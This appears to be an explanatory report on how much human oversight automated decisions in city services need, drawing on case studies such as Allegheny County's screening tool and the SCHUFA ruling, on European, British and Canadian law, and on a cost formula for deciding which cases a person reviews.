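# Human oversight of automated decisions in city services: how much is needed and how the division of work is changing

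## What it means for a person to oversee a city's automated decisions

Cities and other public bodies use software to score, rank, flag and sometimes settle cases in policing, welfare, health, education and traffic enforcement. An automated decision is an outcome that software produces for a person or place, whether or not a person then confirms it. Public bodies usually promise that a person stays in charge. This is called human oversight, which means that a person monitors an automated system and has the power to step in and change what it does. Five decisions that a city resident may face show how much the overseer's job varies.

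A speeding fine can involve almost no human work. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Netherlands issued these fines at the time. A roadside camera photographed the licence plate, administrative staff at the police entered the data into a computer, and a central collection agency's system turned the file into a fine and sent it out. An official looked at the case only if the driver appealed.

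When someone reports suspected neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener gathers the details. Software then uses county records to produce a score from 1 to 20, which estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years. Screeners and their supervisors decide whether to open an investigation, but some scores set a default (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The default is to investigate if the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16. The default is not to investigate if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default.

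In breast screening, software may determine how many people read a scan. *MASAI*, a Swedish trial of AI in a public screening programme, used software to sort scans by risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the routing: one radiologist read the scans at low or intermediate risk, two read those at high risk, and the software also gave the radiologists decision support. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

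Essay-marking software typically gives a mark by comparing a pupil's text with essays that people have already marked. A teacher may check all of its marks, a few, or none. A live facial recognition camera compares passers-by with a watchlist and raises an alert when the similarity passes a set threshold. An officer then compares the two faces and decides whether to stop the person.

A reviewer is an official or contractor who checks a machine's output in an individual case. Some reviews are nominal, meaning the reviewer signs off with no realistic chance of noticing or changing a wrong output. In a substantive review, the reviewer examines the case, can change the outcome, and sometimes does so for good reason. The signed records of the two can look identical.

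### How discretion moved from officials to designers

Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes based on the particular case. Much of it used to belong to staff who dealt directly with the public. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats and argued in 1980 that their routines and shortcuts amounted to policy-making.

Bovens and Zouridis trace such officials through the history of Dutch student grants. In the early decades, they knew many of their applicants, sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing, and had a great deal of leeway over the size of a grant. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. A girl could get a smaller grant than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes.

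Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store files and print letters. But automating one step forces an agency to standardise the step before it. A letter template needs fixed categories of decision, the categories need fixed criteria, and the criteria need a form that collects exactly those facts. By the early 1980s the officer could only accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice pressed a button to accept. Bovens and Zouridis call such an organisation a screen-level bureaucracy. In 1986 a new law set out the assessment in such detail that the computer no longer needed the officer's approval. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

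From about 1996 applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear as well. A system-level bureaucracy was emerging, in which staff build the systems, manage the process, or deal with questions and complaints, and nobody handles ordinary cases. Discretion now lies with the designers, lawyers and IT specialists who turn a statute into code. They have to decide what a vague term means, and their decision then applies to every applicant. The Dutch designers put their own reading of the travel-expenses rules into the student-finance algorithm, and an administrative court rejected that reading.

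Whether this is a loss depends on which official you have in mind. Software does not detect the car outside. But Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies that found the legal quality of decisions rose sharply where expert systems fully supported them. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence calls for. They therefore suggest that the screen-level arrangement, in which an official at a screen confirms a computer's proposal, may be the worst of the three. This is awkward because many promises of human oversight amount to that arrangement.

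Their account concerns what they call decision-making factories, large agencies that handle thousands of cases under if/then rules. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. The speeding fine therefore fits their account well, while the essay mark, the breast scan and the face alert belong to the kinds of work they were unsure about.

### Cities that act on data by themselves

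*The rise of AI urbanism in post-smart cities* (Cugurullo, Caprotti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes automation, in which a machine repeats a programmed action, from autonomy, in which it selects the action itself. In a "smart city", a dashboard collects figures on energy use, for example, and a manager decides what to do about them. A "city brain", a large platform that runs traffic and other services in real time, sets the traffic strategy directly. The most extreme case is the "autonomous city", where AI performs social and managerial functions without supervision. The paper describes early signs of it in projects such as Neom in Saudi Arabia, but leaves open whether it will arrive.

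Their article is a critical commentary, stronger on where such systems could lead than on who checks them now. One of its examples is less autonomous than it first appears, since police officers interpret the output of Palantir's predictive software before they act on it. Greater autonomy, in the article's sense, also does not always mean less human checking. The Dutch speed camera applies a rigid rule and nobody reviews the ordinary fine, whereas the Swedish screening software is a neural network and at least one radiologist reads every scan.

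Letting automated systems make decisions is a political choice. Agencies, councils, auditors and the public can contest that choice. Their control over whether and how a public body adopts a system is institutional oversight, which is separate from checking individual cases.

### In, on and over the loop

Three terms describe a person's role in overseeing automated decisions. Someone in the loop approves each case. Someone on the loop watches the system run and steps in when there are exceptions. Someone over the loop sets the aims and reviews the overall results.

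People use phrases such as "human in the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that this one can refer to an annotator who labels training examples or to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test instead, based on whether the process would produce a decision if the person did nothing. A person whose action is necessary for a decision is a "gate", while a person who can stop or alter a decision that would otherwise go ahead is a "switch". Two adjacent levels on a standard scale of automation differ in this way. At one, the computer needs approval before it acts, so nothing happens if the person does not respond; at the other, the person has a limited time to veto the decision before it takes effect.

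People can also correct automated decisions at different times. An operator may intervene live, an auditor may review last week's log and change the settings for next week, and an official may set limits in advance and revise them as results come in. "Over the loop" roughly refers to the roles of the auditor and the official. Their changes affect later decisions, so they don't help a resident whose case went wrong this morning.

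On Baum and Laux's account, a person oversees an automated process only if they are systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor it and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. Clicking "approve" is a step in the process and does not by itself make someone an overseer. The grants officer who pressed the button in the early 1980s was part of the process in this sense, because a timer wired to the same button would have produced much the same grants.

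One person can be both operator and overseer, but the roles conflict because someone whose job is to keep cases moving is badly placed to doubt the process. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across cases, or designing the system to show where the operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. Their work is a taxonomy, so it doesn't measure how often approvers fail. An approver can still review the substance of each case, like a radiologist who reads each scan carefully.

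Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the word "loop" in "human in the loop". In a remotely controlled robot, sensors report to a controller, instructions go back to the motors, and a person can be part of that loop. A decision about a benefit claim does not routinely flow back to the places its data came from. The everyday meaning adds to the confusion, since keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to act. They use "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", to mean mentioning a human in order to show a system in its best light. There can also be a legal motive, because UK and EU data protection rules use meaningful human involvement to test whether a decision is solely automated.

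Their remedy is to ask what effect the person has on the decision and what work shows that effect. Researchers often leave this unspecified as well. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for large language models, which are AI systems that generate text, and found that researchers invoke oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

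### Three reasons for wanting a person

A public body may want a person to catch the machine's errors, judge individual cases, or be answerable for the result. These purposes are easy to confuse, and a job designed for one can be useless for the others.

To catch a machine's errors, people need information or skill that the machine lacks, and they need to apply it where mistakes are likely. Not every case needs the same number of human checks. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the MASAI trial, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, yet screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 people screened, compared with 5.0 without it, and false positives did not rise significantly. These figures don't separate the effect of sending the second reader to the riskier scans from that of the software's decision support, which the radiologists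 also had. But they are evidence against the assumption that less human checking must mean more missed cases.

Judging the individual case is a different job from checking for errors, because the machine may have made none. Before 1990, a Dutch driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might get a lower fine from the public prosecutor. Under the automated system that Bovens and Zouridis describe, the law no longer permitted this. A reviewer who checks only whether the camera read the plate correctly would uphold the fine even if the sign was missing. The driver needs someone who can consider facts the form doesn't cover and has the discretion to act on them.

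Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses and a charter that guarantees an individual assessment on request. The person who does these assessments need not see the other cases, but assessment on request helps only residents who know to ask. It also brings back some of the unevenness that automation removed.

Lami and Moroni (2026) argue in *Urban decision-making is not so much a matter of intelligence* that in a democracy, public institutions owe citizens a justification because they have authority over them. The person who answers for a decision must have been able to act otherwise, and must understand the decision well enough to explain it. That person could be the head of an agency or the designer of a system, even though neither handles individual cases.

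Appointing someone who has no real choice does not provide oversight. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The finding concerns how responsible people felt, not whether anyone could fairly blame them. Still, an official who sees no connection between their approval and the outcome will struggle to account for that outcome.

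### Four conditions, and a test on the child-protection call

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a yardstick for telling nominal from substantive review. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and argue that a person oversees effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power. The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is a "pseudo-option", and so is an override that the organisation ignores.
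- Epistemic access. The person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would lead to. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control. The person can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, as does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions. The person wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests their due weight. Indifference fails this condition, and so does using the override to discriminate.

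Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and that such a person is effective if they also have fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and the account deliberately leaves open how much is enough in a given setting. It can therefore be used to find a weakness in a review, but not to decide whether the review is adequate.

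Allegheny County's screening tool, in use since 2016, has been studied enough to test the conditions on a real case. Staff clearly have causal power, because their override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the machine's recommendation, is well above zero. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff agreed with 61% of automatic flags for investigation between December 2016 and November 2018, so they overrode roughly four in ten. A 2018 study that the county cites found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of such flags.

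Screeners know the details of the allegation, while the score is based on administrative records. According to research that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises, a glitch during the tool's first year showed screeners some wrong scores, and their decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. This is good evidence that they were judging the family and not just the score. But screeners told researchers that they did not know what data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly different details to find out.

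Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they were unlikely to change a decision to fit a risk score. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said it weighted past records heavily and lacked context.

Self-control is harder to judge from outside. The intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day, but a screener's self-control depends on how many of those they handle and how tired they are. There are also warning signs about intentions. Some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing with it required. Sterz and colleagues anticipate that a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand. Designers cannot rule out ill will, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of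 AI* (2025) concedes, but they can make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as supporting professional judgment, not replacing it. The evidence mostly supports this, though much of it comes from the county's favourable summary of other people's research. Human review there is substantive, and its main weakness is that reviewers know little about the tool. It is harder to say whether they are right to overrule it. A supervisor who rejects a flag may be sparing a family a needless investigation or leaving a child in danger, and the override rate counts both the same way.

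## When the law requires a person to decide

Suppose a tenant applies to her city for housing benefit. Software compares her form with tax records, earlier claims and address data, estimates that she probably lives with a partner whose income she has not declared, and recommends refusal. The city might send the refusal letter without anyone opening her file, after an official confirms the recommendation in a few seconds, or after an official phones her, reads the tenancy agreement and then decides. She gets the same letter in each case, but whether the refusal is lawful can depend on which of these happened and on where she lives.

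### Europe's limit on "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by machines alone. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), set out three conditions in its 2023 judgment on credit scores, *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA. All must be met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is unlawful in principle, whether or not the person complains.

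A machine may decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A city that refuses benefits this way would normally need an authorising law, because a benefit is not a contract and a tenant who needs the money is hardly free to withhold consent. The CJEU also held that such a law must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision.

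The letter that nobody checked is unlawful unless a law authorises the automated decision. The case of the official who confirms in a few seconds is harder to judge, because Article 22 does not define how much human work stops a decision from being "solely" automated.

The SCHUFA judgment deals with one way around the rule. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

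The court ruled that calculating the score was itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's application. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank generally couldn't have given her one because it wouldn't have known how the score worked.

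This helps the tenant if her city buys its risk score from an outside body and nearly always follows it. The city could not avoid Article 22 by having an official sign the refusals. But the judgment does not settle how much an official must do, because the court did not examine the work of the bank's staff. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated, and the court used the bank's reliance on the score to show that the scoring had a significant effect.

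The court's worry about a gap in protection also arose from a three-party arrangement. The argument is weaker when a city calculates its own scores, because the city can be asked to explain them. A letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, summarises the judgment without this limit. According to the letter, a decision is automated if the outcome mainly depends on an automatically generated probability, even when a person takes the final step.

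The Dutch data protection authority has tried to distinguish selecting a file from deciding it. In its advice on Article 22, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may, without a specific law, use software to select people for closer review, provided that they investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassess it periodically, and have a person meaningfully assess each selected case. The city could therefore let software select the tenant's file. But if officials then refused nearly everyone the software selected, the selection would start to resemble the SCHUFA score.

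### What the Uber fine tested

In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked with the Dutch on the case, confirms the amount. Software had deactivated drivers' accounts, temporarily for suspected fraud and either temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

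The fine is not final. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reported for Reuters that the decision was dated 17 August and that Uber said it would appeal. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, a trade-press account, reports that Uber has since appealed. The fine also covers a second breach, failing to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions, and the published summary does not show how the fine is split between the two.

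The case is less useful as a test of human intervention than its size suggests, because the authority found that nobody was involved and so did not have to decide whether a quick confirmation would have been enough. Uber disputes part of that finding, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. It also calls the fine disproportionate, since low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. If a court accepts that people took part in the permanent deactivations, it may have to decide what the law required them to do.

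Two points do carry over to the tenant. First, temporary suspensions counted as significant because drivers could not earn while their accounts were blocked, so a city that automatically stops her payments during an investigation would have trouble calling that a minor step. Second, the timing of human review matters. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. On that view, a complaints process after an automated decision has taken effect is not enough.

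Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal also made explicit that a company may automate a decision even where a person could have made it. In March 2026 EDRi, a digital-rights campaign group, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* that a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped the rewrite.

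### Britain's move from prohibition to permission

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

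A British council no longer needs to fit an automated refusal into one of three exceptions, but it must tell the tenant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive information such as health data. If her claim depends on a disability, the council would normally need both a law that requires or authorises the decision and a recognised reason of substantial public interest.

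For most refusals, then, human review can take place after the letter is sent instead of before, and only if the tenant asks for it. She therefore needs to know that she can ask. PPC Land reports that in a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in. The figure may differ in Britain, but the problem is unlikely to be limited to the Netherlands.

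The new law also defines the boundary. A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In draft guidance published in March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator lists what the person should do or have:

- Timing. They review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome, and before the council applies it to the tenant.
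- Influence. They are able to affect the result.
- Authority. They have the discretion and the power to change the decision.
- Training. They have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks.
- Attention to the data. They take into account the information and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO wants reviewers to apply it every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because if a council checks one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen have had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because it happens before anyone applies, and neither does entering the data. The clerks who entered Dutch students' forms after 1986 would fail this test, although they handled every application.

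The official who confirms in a few seconds probably fails it too, at least if they never look at the data behind the estimate. The one who rings the tenant probably passes, provided they understand the software and are allowed to disagree with it. The draft also tells organisations to record how the person was involved.

Of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, the list covers power and knowledge well. It covers self-control less fully, since it sets no limit on caseload or fatigue, and it has no criterion for fitting intentions. An official with full authority and good training could meet the listed criteria on paper even with 200 files to clear by five o'clock.

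The criteria are still a draft. The consultation on them closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" in a report on online advertising dated 13 November (ICO, 2026). A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is also planned, and the regulator was still collecting evidence for it in October (Rijo, 2026). The code will carry more weight than ordinary guidance because the regulator takes it into account in enforcement.

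The British rules give councils an incentive to present a nominal review as an official's decision if nobody checks how the review was done. A council that admits its software decides must offer the tenant the safeguards in Articles 22A to 22D. It doesn't have to offer them if it says an official decided, although the tenant keeps her ordinary rights of appeal. This is one reason it matters that the criteria become final and that somebody checks the records.

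### The duty to inquire when software only advises

When an official actually makes a decision, the rules on solely automated decisions no longer apply, but English public law still governs how the official reaches it. In the leading case, *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), a newly elected council in Greater Manchester had dropped its predecessor's plan to turn grammar schools into comprehensives, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead. The House of Lords ruled his order unlawful. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

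Lawyers call this the Tameside duty of inquiry, and it applies naturally to advice from software. The housing official must decide whether the tenant has a partner who lives with her, and a probability is only indirect evidence of that. Reasonable steps might include finding out which records produced the estimate, checking that they concern the right person, and asking the tenant. If the main evidence is that a man's bank statements go to her address, a phone call could establish that he is her brother, or that he moved out last year.

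The duty is therefore useful where the data-protection tests no longer help, since it concerns the quality of the inquiry and not only the presence of a person. But judges apply it with restraint. In a 2014 case over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it should step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. An official who read the file but did not phone might well survive a challenge, particularly if the software had a good record.

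### Rules that turn on discretion

In some countries, whether a person must decide depends on the type of decision. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an agency to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a protected margin of judgment. The idea is that software may apply a rule that leads to one correct answer, but an official must choose when more than one answer would be lawful.

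German housing benefit falls under the country's social code rather than section 35a. The equivalent provision, section 31a of the code's tenth book, is looser. It permits full automation as long as no official needs to handle the individual case, but it requires the agency to consider important facts that the applicant states and the automatic procedure would miss. If the tenant writes on her form that the man at her address is her brother, the agency cannot lawfully use a program that ignores the comment to decide her claim. This requirement helps her, but somebody has to build a system that recognises which comments matter.

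Finland spelled out a similar idea in amendments to its Administrative Procedure Act that took effect in May 2023. An authority may automate a case if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The automation must follow rules that people have written in advance from the applicable law. The government intended this requirement to exclude systems that learn their own rules from data. In the tenant's case, an official would have to decide whether she lives with a partner. Software could then add up the incomes, compare the total with the limit and send the refusal. She could ask the authority to correct the refusal, and a person would have to handle that request.

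Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, took a different view in April 2019. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts across the country. Some were sent to provinces far from home, while places they would have preferred went to lower-ranked colleagues, and nobody could explain why. The court treated the algorithm as an administrative act in digital form, which meant that teachers had to be able to learn how it worked and judges had to be able to review it fully. It also considered automation best suited to standard procedures that involve no discretion.

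That December the same court found no reason in principle to limit algorithms to such procedures, but it set conditions. The people affected must be able to know that an algorithm is in use and understand its logic. The algorithm must not discriminate or be the only basis for the decision, and a person must be able to check the automated result and confirm or refute it. The supplier's commercial confidentiality did not justify keeping the algorithm secret. Under these rulings an Italian city could use software to judge whether the tenant has a partner, which Finnish law would leave to an official, but a person would have to be able to check the software's answer and refute it.

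The weakness of a discretion test is that it depends on a decision's legal form rather than how seriously it affects people. A family may lose its home because its income is one euro over the limit, but the test would not require an official because the rule leaves nothing to decide. It would require one for a small discretionary grant for a street party.

### Rules that turn on impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, bases the required level of human involvement on how much harm a decision could do. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. These range from brief, reversible effects at Level I to irreversible, permanent ones at Level IV. At Levels I and II, the software may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels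 III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision.

The directive does not bind cities, but it shows how such a rule would treat the tenant. The level depends largely on which harm the assessor considers. If the city wrongly refuses a benefit and pays it two months later, the harm looks reversible and short-term, which suggests Level II, where no official has to make the decision. If she is evicted in those two months, the harm is hard to undo, which suggests Level III. The questionnaire rates the whole system in advance, so it can't distinguish a tenant with savings from one already behind on her rent.

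The way the score is calculated can also affect whether a person must take the final decision. A raw score above 50% puts a system at Level III, where a person must. But a department that earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards may deduct 15% from its impact score. A system that starts at 55% would then fall to Level II and no longer need a person to take the final decision. Rewarding safeguards such as consultation and testing makes some sense, but they don't do the same job as a person who can hear that the man at the address is a brother.

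### The EU AI Act and oversight that works

The rules so far mainly determine whether a person must take part. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

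The system must enable its overseers to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override or reverse a result, and stop it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias. How much of this a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it is used. For most systems the article does not require a person to approve every case, but it does require two people to check certain biometric matches.

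The company that supplies the software must make effective oversight possible, and the city that uses it must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The British draft criteria do not include the word "support", which a city could reasonably read as including time.

These rules cover the tenant's case because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. The exemption for minor preparatory tasks does not apply, since this system builds a profile of her. But the Act covers AI, not software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so Article 14 would not apply to a program that compares her income with a fixed limit, however serious the result.

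She may also have to wait, because the duties for systems on this list, originally due to start in August 2026, have been postponed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies as the reasons. Systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that installed its benefits software this year could run it for more than three years before Article 14 applied.

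In the same regulation, the European Parliament and Council relaxed a duty that affects reviewers' training. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support it. For high-risk systems, the separate requirement to assign trained and competent overseers is meant to fill that gap once it takes effect.

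### What the tests leave undefined

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per official. In one ICO example, a manager issues a warning for lateness after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but does not specify how long the manager spent on the review or whether they asked the employee about it. That may be fine for a late arrival. Deciding whether two people live as a couple takes more scrutiny, and officials have to guess how much.

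There is also no figure for excessive reliance. In SCHUFA, refusal in almost all cases was clearly enough to count as excessive. Staff in Allegheny County overrode roughly four in ten automatic flags for investigation, so it would be hard to describe them as bound by the score. There is little guidance for cases between these two. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, since officials may agree with software because they have stopped thinking or because it is usually right.

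It is also unclear when software makes a decision. The ICO says that a system makes no decision of its own when it simply applies a rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Yet it also counts refusing housing support and issuing a fine as significant decisions. Refusing support because a tenant's income exceeds a fixed limit could count as either a decision by the software or the application of a rule. If it counts as the application of a rule, the tenant loses the data-protection safeguards, even though the income figure may be wrong. Such cases are also the easiest for a city to automate.

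The largest omission in these rules is a standard for results. The data-protection tests depend on whether a person could change the decision, but they don't require the changes to be improvements. Article 14 comes closer because its purpose is to reduce risk, but it sets no error rate that the overseer must meet. An official who read every file carefully could satisfy all the British criteria even if most of the refusals they overturned were correct.

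## How a system chooses which cases a person sees

A reviewer can correct only the cases that reach them. Routing is the rule that determines which cases the software settles and which go to a person. If a city's software handles 10,000 housing-benefit claims a month and officials have time to read 1,000, even careful reading will not catch errors in the other 9,000.

### Four routing rules and the errors they miss

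Many systems give each output a confidence score, an estimate of how likely it is to be right, and send anything below a set level to a person. This focuses human time on cases the software handles poorly, but it misses mistakes that get high scores. For example, if the software mistakes a tenant's brother for her partner, the resulting refusal may get a high score because a shared address is usually good evidence of a shared household, and no official will open her file.

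A city can instead route claims by outcome, approving them automatically and sending every proposed refusal to an official. An official would then read the tenant's claim, but nobody would review the wrong approvals. Some people would receive money they don't qualify for, and some of them would have to pay it back. Others would receive too little, and no official would notice because a claim paid at half of what is owed still counts as approved.

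Random sampling selects cases regardless of their score or outcome. If officials re-read 10% of claims, any particular error has a 90% chance of getting through, so sampling protects few individuals. But unlike the other rules, officials can use it to estimate how often the machine goes wrong across all cases, including those where its score was high and nobody complained. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the officials spot errors when they re-read.

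Under the last rule, a person reviews a case only if someone objects, as with the Dutch speeding fines. This is cheap, and it can bring in facts that only the person affected knows, such as who the man at the address is. But it misses errors that people don't notice or can't afford to contest, and nearly all errors in their favour.

### When a review is worth its cost

The engineer C. K. Chow gave an early rule for when to refer a case, in papers from 1957 and 1970 on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could decline to classify a smudged character instead of guessing, which engineers call the reject option. Chow showed that it should decline whenever the chance of a wrong guess exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than declining.

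Chow's rule puts a fixed price on declining. A public body also has to allow for reviewers who miss errors or introduce new ones. Its calculation needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that the machine's output is wrong
- d, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong output
- f, the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one
- L, the harm when a wrong output stands
- M, the harm when a reviewer overturns a right output
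- c, the cost of the review

Without a review, the expected harm is pL. With one, the city pays c, still suffers L when the output is wrong and the reviewer misses it, and suffers M when the output is right and the reviewer overturns it. Review therefore pays when

pL > c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fM

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides leaves pdL > c + fM − pfM. Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

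p > (c + fM) / (dL + fM)

Suppose a review costs 5, either kind of mistake does 500 of harm, and reviewers overturn 2% of right outputs. The top of the fraction is 5 + 10 = 15. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the bottom is 400 + 10 = 410, and review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 3.7%. If they catch only 10%, the bottom falls to 60 and the threshold rises to 25%.

| Reviewer | d | f | Review pays when p exceeds |
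|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.02 | 3.7% |
| Careful but quick to overrule | 0.8 | 0.10 | 12.2% |
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.02 | 25% |

The top row is Chow's case, where the threshold is c/L. On this calculation, a city whose reviewers miss most errors should order far fewer reviews, or improve the reviewers first. If they caught only 1% of errors, no case would be worth reviewing. Even if reviews were free (c = 0), the careful reviewer would do more harm than good on outputs with less than a 2.4% chance of being wrong.

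The formula also explains why a system might route cases by the direction of the proposed decision. Suppose that wrongly refusing an eligible tenant does 5,000 of harm, while wrongly paying an ineligible one does 500. For a proposed refusal, L is 5,000 and M is 500, so the careful reviewer should look at the case once the chance of error passes about 0.4%. For a proposed approval, L is 500 and M is 5,000, and the threshold is 21%.

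All of this depends on knowing d and f, which a city has to measure, for instance by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue.

### What expected cost leaves out

In Britain, the tenant has a right to ask for human intervention after an automated refusal, whether p, the chance of error, was 30% or 0.3%. A city can use the formula to decide which other cases to review, but not to turn down her request.

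The harm also varies between people, but a single value of L does not reflect these differences, and neither does Canada's questionnaire. An average value of p also hides differences between groups. Software that is right 99% of the time overall may be wrong much more often about siblings who share a flat, and a city that applies the average to everyone will not have a person review their cases.

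The formula requires the true chance of error, but the routing software has only a confidence score to use in its place. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much the effect of this substitution can depend on technical settings. Yorke used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The test compared eight configurations that a public body might reasonably choose, such as including worked examples in the instructions or asking the model to reason before it answered. Accuracy, measured against labels from human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But one review rule, which flagged every output that scored below 0.99, flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration.

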